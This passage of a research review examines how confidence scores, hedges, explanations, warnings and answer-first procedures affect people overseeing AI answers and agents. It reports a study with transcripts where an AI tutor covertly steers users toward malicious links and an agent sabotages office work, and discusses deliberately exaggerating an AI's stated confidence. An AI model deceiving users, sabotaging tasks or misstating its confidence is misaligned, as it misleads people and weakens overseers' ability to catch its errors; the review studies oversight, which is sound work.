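In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried to repeat the success on other kinds of work. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources. Some test expert knowledge or facts that people can look up, and others require reading a long story. The remaining 306 are transcripts in which an AI may be deceiving someone, and the question is whether its behaviour is suspicious. In one set, a friendly AI tutor may secretly be trying to get a user to click on a dubious link. In another, an AI agent may be sabotaging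 the office task it is carrying out.

GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers averaged the confidence of the runs that gave the winning answer and adjusted these averages to match the model's observed accuracy. They set the thresholds on 40% of the items and tested them on the rest, which is stricter than choosing 0.62 on the test data. They left out one source because the AI got 98% of it right. On the 952 remaining test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, individual people 43.5% and a majority vote of three people 49.9%.

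The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. That amounts to four items, three of them facts that people could look up and one a graduate-level science question. The researchers had planned for an effect as large as the one Jain and colleagues found, and estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting one this small. A test with the usual 5% threshold gives a positive result about that often when there is no effect, so the researchers can't tell the gain from zero.

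Part of the explanation is that there was little to gain. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. But the rules captured only about a twentieth of that possible gain, because people did no better than the AI on the items where it was least confident. On those 122 test items, roughly an eighth of the total, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the people's majority vote 35.2%, so sending them all to people would have lowered overall accuracy slightly. In the DeepMind study, people were nearly 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI on a similar share of the items.

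The difference comes mostly from the tasks. Someone with a search engine can check a sentence about a bridge even when the AI's runs disagree about it, but an organic chemistry question on which GPT-5-mini has low confidence is usually also too hard for an online worker. On the 191 items the researchers selected for low confidence, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, with an AUROC of about 0.81. Low confidence marked many of the AI's errors, but people couldn't correct them.

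The deception transcripts had the opposite problem, because people had something to add there. In the tutor transcripts, people were right slightly more often than the AI (83% against 82%), and they made different mistakes. They noticed social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards someone's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats, such as disguised links. A signal that distinguished these two kinds of case could have raised accuracy. But the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50 on these transcripts, and none of the 39 ways the researchers tried of calculating it did better than 0.53. On the sabotage transcripts, the AI was highly confident but right only 59% of the time, and recalibrating the scores can't fix this.

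For comparison, the error counts in the DeepMind study give an AUROC of about 0.68 when confidence is recorded only as above or below 0.62, and the AUROC for the exact scores was probably higher. That study had both confidence scores that helped identify errors and people who could fix them, a combination that was rare in the broader study.

Both studies used online workers and AI models that newer ones have surpassed. Xu and colleagues note that domain experts might do much better on the science questions, which would make routing more useful there.

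### Two answers instead of one

The two-answer display showed the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation but no confidence score. On the 122 low-confidence items, it raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own accuracy.

| | AI's first choice right (46 items) | AI's first choice wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 43.5% | 19.3% |
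| With two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain | 17.4 points | 5.3 points (not significant) |

Xu and colleagues call this asymmetry over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the strict definition because people did no worse on the AI's errors than they had done alone. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13, so the display could have been harmless or fairly helpful. Still, people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong and 77% when it was right, so they didn't distinguish well between good and bad suggestions. A second answer can correct an error only if it is right and people take it seriously, and the researchers noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second.

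AI suggestions can also reduce the benefit of having several people rate each item, which average accuracy doesn't show. Without AI help, replacing one person's answer with a majority vote of three raised accuracy on these items from 28.4% to 35.2%. When people saw the two suggestions, voting raised it only from 38.3% to 38.5%. People who have all read the same suggestion tend to make the same mistake, which a vote can't correct. In the DeepMind study, majority voting still helped raters who saw only evidence, raising accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%, although they also had more votes per item. The two-answer experiment had just 46 participants, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

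Another display in the same study did show confidence. GPT-5-mini broke each item into about nine smaller questions and proposed an answer to each, with a green badge if its confidence was at least 80% and an orange one if it was lower. People had to answer the orange questions themselves and could override the proposed answers to the green ones. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. The display helped with facts that people could look up one at a time, but final answers were no better overall than those of unassisted people.

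On the 17 deception items, every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned the transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In the tutor and sabotage transcripts, it marked nearly all of its questions green. The badges may have been accurate about the gardening, but they directed people's attention within a list that didn't include whether the tutor was acting suspiciously.

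### Agents and code

An overseer of an AI agent has to judge its actions, often without seeing them directly. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether it helps when the AI expresses doubt. In their task, a person described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 picked one of 24 similar pieces and placed it on a board the person couldn't see. The AI often just repeated the person's vague description, which sounded like confirmation. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each placement or respond another way, such as by undoing it or asking the AI to check. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

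Each participant saw one of five versions. The d′ and c values come from the average acceptance rates:

| Version | Wrong placements not accepted | Right placements not accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 22% | 21% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Message plus exact description of the piece | 43% | 21% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Description, plus hedges on about half the errors | 64% | 26% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
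| Description, plus hedges where the AI was unsure | 50% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 70% | 35% | 0.90 | −0.07 |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. They did considerably better when the message described the piece, though the AI sounded just as confident. When the researchers also added hedges to placements they knew were wrong, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

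No real system could place hedges that way, because it would have to know its own errors. The more realistic version added the same wording wherever the AI's stated uncertainty was high. Both kinds of hedge made people equally cautious, as the values of c show, but discernment was much lower with the realistic ones. Of the 42 placements with a realistic hedge, 69% were wrong, barely more than the 64% among all placements. People accepted the 13 right placements with a realistic hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same placements had only a description. People with realistic hedges also appeared to do worse than people with descriptions alone, but that difference wasn't significant.

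The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it didn't reflect one common source of error, pieces that look alike. In separate tests, replacing distinct pieces with look-alikes raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the AI's uncertainty. The AI tended to choose the wrong look-alike almost as confidently as it had chosen the right piece. The participants judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences, so live overseers might behave differently.

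There is less evidence about software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and calibration among people who review AI-written code. Recent experiments have mostly measured the reviewers' confidence instead of showing them the AI's. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, or statements of what code should do. They accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, for a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 0.6. They felt about equally sure of both kinds of judgment. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more confident.

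Two small studies of AI agents found similar overconfidence among overseers. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often highly confident while missing silent defects in a coding agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's work on the web. Their 12 participants found errors faster with the new design but no more accurately, and when they missed an error, they were surer that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These results weaken the case that a confidence score would fix the problem, because an overseer who is already sure of a wrong answer has little reason to consider the score.

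The closest equivalent to a confidence display for code is highlighting the parts that may be wrong, and here too the choice of signal seems to matter. *HiLDe* (2025) reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighting the words a model was unsure about gave programmers no advantage over no highlighting. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) cites Vasconcelos and colleagues for the finding that programmers benefit when highlights correctly mark code that needs repair. A model's uncertainty often fails to identify that code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examined the 10% of each program in which the model was least confident. On one benchmark, two of the models were substantially more confident in those parts when the program was wrong than when it was right, so a reviewer who followed highlights based on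 confidence would have focused most on the programs that worked.

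## Which displays and procedures preserve independent judgment?

A display or procedure preserves independent judgment if overseers who use it do no worse on the items the AI gets wrong than comparable people working without the AI. Overseers who ignored the AI would meet this standard but gain nothing from its advice, so the display or procedure's effect on items the AI gets right also matters, as does the time it takes.

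Showing that people do no worse with an AI's advice than without it takes a lot of data. Suppose unassisted people correctly answer 60% of the items that the AI gets wrong. To rule out a drop of more than five percentage points, researchers would need around 740 judgments of such items in each group, and more if each person supplied several. Smaller trials often find no significant harm whether or not there is any. Many trials also lack an unassisted group, so they can only compare one display with another. Of the displays described so far, the search results with quoted evidence that Jain and colleagues showed to fact-checkers came closest to meeting this standard.

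### Answering before seeing the advice

One way to protect people's judgment is to have them record an answer before they see the AI's. They then have to look for their own reasons, which could help them tell right advice from wrong. But people also discount advice that conflicts with an opinion they already hold, which makes them slower to accept both right and wrong advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an early test of "cognitive forcing", making people think a problem through before they accept an AI's answer. This reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing people explanations of the AI's recommendation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and participants tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less. However, explanations can themselves increase over-reliance, so doing better than people who saw them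 doesn't show that participants judged as well as they would have alone.

Later experiments show that people can still over-rely on AI advice when they answer first. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The logic advice was right half the time. In the group with no safeguard beyond answering first, people whose first answer differed from the logic advice switched to it 56% of the time when it was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong (d′ of about 0.26). The 56% overstates the harm, because some people switched from one wrong answer to another.

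In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered science questions before seeing the AI's answer. Each question had only two options, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI answer had started out right. When the advice came from a real language model, people who reported high trust in it gave up their right answer in 56% of those cases. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so they can't show how much answering first helped.

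If people record an answer before seeing the AI's, their employer can send every disagreement to a second reviewer, even when the person later switches to the AI's answer. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, that reviewer would see about 13 cases per 100 in which the AI was wrong and the person was initially right, including the few in which the person later accepted the AI's error. The reviewer would also see about 21 cases per 100 in which the AI was right and the person was initially wrong.

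The main drawback of requiring a first answer is time, since the overseer does the whole task before seeing the AI's advice. Bo and colleagues found that people answering the logic questions spent less time on the advice than on their first answer. An employer could limit the extra time by requiring first answers only on a random sample of items, which would also provide a running estimate of how well overseers do unassisted.

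### Percentages, frequencies and sets of answers

A label is quicker to read than a percentage but less precise. If "high" covers 80% to 100%, overseers can't tell an answer at 82% from one at 98%, though the first is nine times as likely to be wrong. A frequency, such as "right on 9 of 10 similar cases", shows more clearly what the number refers to, but it depends on which cases count as similar. The trials described earlier used all three formats, but their tasks differed too much to show which is best.

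A display can also show a set of plausible answers, with more answers when the AI is less sure. In a method called conformal prediction, the designer uses a sample of items with known answers to set a probability cutoff, so that the options above it include the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. With a cutoff of 30%, the display would show one answer if the AI gave three options probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and two if it gave them 45%, 40% and 15%. The overseer then has to choose between answers when the AI is unsure.

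The 90% is an average over all items, so it doesn't protect overseers from confident errors. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 sets, of which 700 contain a single answer and 100 lack the right answer. If 50 of those 100 are single-answer sets, the overseer gets no warning that they are wrong. The two-answer display that Xu and colleagues tested gives only indirect evidence about answer sets, because it always showed two answers, so the size of the set couldn't signal uncertainty.

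### Explaining why the AI is unsure

An AI can also explain why it is uncertain, for example by pointing out that two sources disagree. This could help more than a numerical confidence score because the overseer then knows what to check.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of an AI's verdicts and certainty with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw a language model's verdict and certainty score for each claim, and could open the two documents they were based on. One group got no further explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw which passages had raised or lowered the AI's certainty score. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

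| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 | 0.05 |

The differences between groups were not significant, and people in all three were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The experiment had no unassisted group, so it can't show whether any of the displays preserved independent judgment.

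The researchers chose the claims so that the AI's certainty was unrelated to whether its verdict was right. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed this. The scores could also confuse a careful reader. For example, the AI judged one claim false with 31% certainty, which on a true-or-false question would normally mean the claim is more likely true.

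Participants who saw reasons for the uncertainty (55%) or for the verdict (57%) were also less likely to open all the documents than those who saw no explanation (83%). Checking matters when the explanation is wrong. For the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, the uncertainty explanation quoted a fragment containing the words "never generate" as agreeing, but the fragment came from a headline denying that a professor had made that claim. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes this experiment, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

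The most useful observation for oversight may come from the pilot sessions, in which Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people respond to AI advice, so they added a time limit and instead asked people whether to use the AI's verdict. An employer who wants independent judgment might prefer the original question. Only three people took part in the pilot sessions, so this is an idea to test rather than a finding.

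### The best support depends on the task

Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of support on two tasks, using separate groups of 20 students for each. The tasks were the abstract visual puzzles described earlier and LSAT logic questions. The AI was right on six of ten items in each task. The table shows how often students agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they found the right answer when it was wrong.

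| What students saw with the AI's answer | Puzzles, AI right | Puzzles, AI wrong | Logic, AI right | Logic, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, students who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and corrected it 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations written by human experts, those rates were 68.3% and 36.2%. Both rates were highest with the AI's explanations, and overall accuracy with them (72.5%) was significantly higher than with any other support.

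On the puzzles, the kinds of support did not differ by a statistically significant amount, although probabilities looked best when the AI was wrong. Students working without the AI solved 24.6% of all the puzzles, but Cohen and colleagues don't report how they did on the ones the AI got wrong. On those puzzles, students may have done worse with explanations than working without the AI, and may have done better with probabilities, but we can't tell from the published averages. The logic experiment had no unassisted group.

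The researchers offer several reasons for the contrast. A written argument is easy to compare with a written question, while students have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. The probabilities were also more informative on the puzzles, where the AI often spread them across several options, than on the logic questions, where it often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. The two experiments also used different AI models, so they can't isolate any one cause.

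Each figure for the AI's errors comes from only 80 answers. The paper also gives the same test statistic for error correction on the logic questions as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did worse on the AI's errors when they saw its reasoning, the opposite of the result on the logic questions, so it makes sense to test a display on the overseer's own task.

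Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's puzzle answer whenever the AI's top probability was far enough above its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, with the gain coming entirely from puzzles the AI got right. On puzzles the AI got wrong, the share of final answers that were right would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%.

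### Helping overseers judge their own confidence

People who are too sure of themselves reject good corrections, and people who are too unsure accept bad ones. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore tried to calibrate people's confidence in their own answers. They first compared three methods with 241 people who predicted incomes without an AI:

- "Think the opposite" had people give reasons why their prediction might be wrong before they rated their confidence.
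- "Thinking in bets" had them stake up to ten coins on each prediction.
- Feedback gave them a practice round of 20 predictions and showed how well their confidence matched their results.

Thinking of opposing reasons, betting, and getting feedback each made people's predictions more accurate than those of a control group. Thinking of opposing reasons and getting feedback also improved calibration, but betting did not. People found thinking of opposing reasons the most mentally demanding. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two groups whose calibration improved did.

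Ma and colleagues then tested feedback with 117 people who saw advice and confidence scores from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Feedback reduced under-reliance and made final answers more accurate, but did not significantly change over-reliance. Part of the benefit may have come from ordinary training, because the feedback group got 20 extra practice questions with answers. That group's first answers were already right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the AI's.

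People who received feedback were more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right, they made more errors than people without feedback. For example, if a well-calibrated overseer is 80% sure of the right answer and the AI is 90% sure of a wrong one, following the higher number means switching to the wrong answer. An overconfident overseer who claimed to be 95% sure would have kept the right one.

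Calibrating overseers therefore makes them depend more on the quality of the AI's confidence, and Ma and colleagues recommend checking the AI's calibration first. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) also proposes influencing people's self-confidence. Any such method could make overseers more likely to accept the AI's confident errors.

### Displays that change with the overseer's trust

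Srinivasan and Thomason tested displays that adapt to how much a person currently trusts the AI. Each participant answered 30 questions. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each question, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

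When the display did not adapt to their trust, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. To counter both tendencies, the adaptive display added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

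Showing supporting explanations when people's trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% across three versions of the experiment, and showing counterarguments when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing either kind all the time was less effective. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counterarguments than when they never saw any. The researchers suspect that people examine counterarguments less closely when they see them on every question.

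The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. At low trust, under-reliance fell from 65% to 44%. At high trust, over-reliance fell from 56% to 42%, which means that when the AI disagreed, people still gave up 42% of the right answers they had reached on their own.

These comparisons also have a statistical weakness. What people see early in the experiment affects how much they trust the AI later, so comparing only moments of high trust may mean comparing different kinds of people or questions in each group.

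In a simpler version, people with high trust had to wait ten seconds before giving their final answer, which also reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. For people with low trust, the researchers instead delayed the AI's answer by ten seconds while showing a message that the AI was thinking. This delay didn't help, and the message was untrue because the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

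The biggest obstacle to using the adaptive display is that it needs a trust rating after every item from people who have just learned the right answer, whereas overseers are needed because the right answers aren't all known. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's interactions with the AI, but the estimates correlated with people's own ratings at no more than 0.51 and were poor at detecting very high or low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason also warn that a system that models trust could manipulate people, and encourage designers to tell users about the modeling.

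### Warnings and instructions to be sceptical

General warnings take almost no effort to add, but unlike a hedge on a particular answer, they don't show an overseer which answers to doubt. Bo and colleagues compared a general reminder to verify the information with two more elaborate approaches. One highlighted words that the language model had been less likely to choose. The other removed the final answer from the advice, so that people had to work out what the AI was recommending. The table covers the logic questions on which people's first answers differed from the advice.

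| Advice | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With a general warning | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| With the answer withheld | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |

The warning was the only approach that significantly improved how well people distinguished right advice from wrong (p = 0.04). But that result comes from just two logic questions, and the warning produced no such improvement on the jar estimates. The researchers also ran 36 comparisons without correcting for their number, so about two would reach significance by chance. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer.

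Highlighting and withholding the answer mainly made people more reluctant to accept advice. Highlighting also lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness. On the jar estimates, people moved towards helpful advice 67% of the time when they had to work out the answer, compared with 91% when they saw it. Working out the answer also made them spend nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took for their first estimate.

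Peters and Scharlau tested a direct instruction to be sceptical in the image-sorting experiment described in the first section. They told all participants that the supposed AI was good at the task but could make errors. They also told half of them that some errors would be obvious to humans and that intuition was useful for spotting others, and asked this half to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The accuracy of the AI's labels started at about 90%, fell in stages to about 45%, and then recovered.

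This experiment comes close to a direct test of independent judgment, because the same people had sorted the images without labels in an earlier session. On wrongly labelled images, d′ fell by 0.64 for people with the sceptical instruction and by 0.68 for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On correctly labelled images, d′ rose by about 1.4 with the instruction and 1.5 without it, a small but statistically credible difference. The instruction therefore slightly reduced the benefit people got from correct labels without clearly protecting them from wrong ones.

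The instruction helped in only one of the four versions of the experiment, the laboratory version with abstract shapes. It was also fairly mild, since it still told people to use the AI. A stronger warning might change behaviour more, but it too would give people no new evidence about which labels were wrong.

### Changing the number on purpose

If people predictably give an AI's advice too little weight, a designer could exaggerate its confidence to compensate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea. The researchers first collected thousands of responses to advice on four tasks, such as identifying the period of a painting or deciding whether a comment was sarcastic. About half the time, people did not change their response at all. The researchers then used these data to train a model that predicts whether advice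 will change someone's response and by how much.

They then looked for the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers, according to the model. For the option that the AI favours, the rule is:

displayed log-odds = α × AI's log-odds + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's real confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, it shows 50% as 73%, 60% as 80%, and 80% as 92%. The best settings in the study exaggerated confidence and included a large β, which suggests that people ignored advice until the displayed confidence was fairly high.

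In an experiment with 50 people per task in the United States, exaggerated confidence improved accuracy on nearly all of the tasks. In a repeat in Britain with two tasks, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings, 1.7 higher on city photographs, and 5.2 higher overall. The advice was right 90% of the time on paintings and 87% on city photographs, well above what people managed alone, so accepting more of it was bound to help on average.

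Vodrahalli and colleagues report these gains for all items together, so the number of errors caught could have fallen despite the gains, as with the invented rater in the first section.

The gain also depends on the AI being much more accurate than the people it advises. In Li, Yang and colleagues' city-photograph experiment, where the AI was only slightly more accurate, exaggerated confidence led people to accept more of its wrong answers but not to reject fewer of its right ones. Understated confidence led them to reject more right answers but not to accept fewer wrong ones.

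The case for altering an AI's stated confidence is that a display should be judged by the decisions people make with it. If people respond to "70%" as they should to "55%", a higher number may give them a more accurate impression. The same reasoning can favour understating confidence when people give advice too much weight, or when missed errors are especially harmful. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the altered number as a possible nudge.

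They also agree that adjusting the stated confidence can mislead users, and they say their methods are not suitable for practical use. If overseers read a confidence figure as the chance that the AI is right, the figure should match that chance. Other people may also rely on the figure, such as a manager who uses recorded confidence to decide which answers need a second check. No single adjustment suits every overseer, because exaggerating confidence to correct one person's excessive doubt will worsen another's excessive trust.

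Overseers may also discover that the display exaggerates the AI's confidence, for example by checking a sample of answers marked "92%" and finding that only 80% are right. They would then have good reason to distrust the display, and might come to distrust the AI's answers too, as Li, Yang and colleagues' participants did after learning that their AI was overconfident. If the designer responded by exaggerating more, overseers could discount the number more, and it would gradually lose its meaning. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test how people adapt over time.

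### The options compared

The table puts each option's effect on the AI's errors first. "Not tested" means that the trials described here include no such comparison.

| Option | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Less over-reliance than with explanations, but people still abandon many right answers | People still refuse some good corrections | Full time for an unassisted answer | Moderate for less over-reliance, weak for matching the baseline |
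| Percentages, labels or frequencies | Depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong | More acceptance when confidence is high | Little time | Moderate that they sway people, weak on the best format |
| Answer sets of varying size | A fixed pair of answers did no measurable harm | A fixed pair helped | More answers to consider | Indirect |
| Explaining uncertainty | No significant difference from a score alone; not tested against unassisted people | No significant difference | Reading time and less checking of sources | One trial with eight claims |
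| Calibrating overseers' own confidence | No significant change in over-reliance | Less under-reliance | A practice round with known answers | One trial with an AI |
| Trust-adaptive explanations | Less over-reliance at high trust, but far from none | Less under-reliance at low trust | Trust ratings and right answers after every item | Several small trials by one team |
| Forced pause at high trust | Less over-reliance | Not tested separately | Ten seconds per pause | One small trial |
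| General warning | Possibly fewer errors accepted | No clear loss | Almost none | Weak, with the benefit on two questions |
| Highlighting uncertain words | More wrong advice rejected on logic questions | Possibly more right advice rejected | More time and lower ratings | One trial |
| Withholding the answer | More wrong advice rejected | Less use of good advice on estimates | Up to nearly twice the relative time | One trial |
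| Instruction to be sceptical | Worse than unassisted, with no clear protection | Slightly less benefit | Almost none | Moderate, with mixed results across four versions |
| Exaggerated confidence | More misuse in one trial | Overall gain when the AI is much more accurate than people | Misleads users and may lose their trust | Moderate for overall accuracy, weak for catching errors |
| Understated confidence | No less misuse in one trial | More good advice rejected | Misleads users | One trial |
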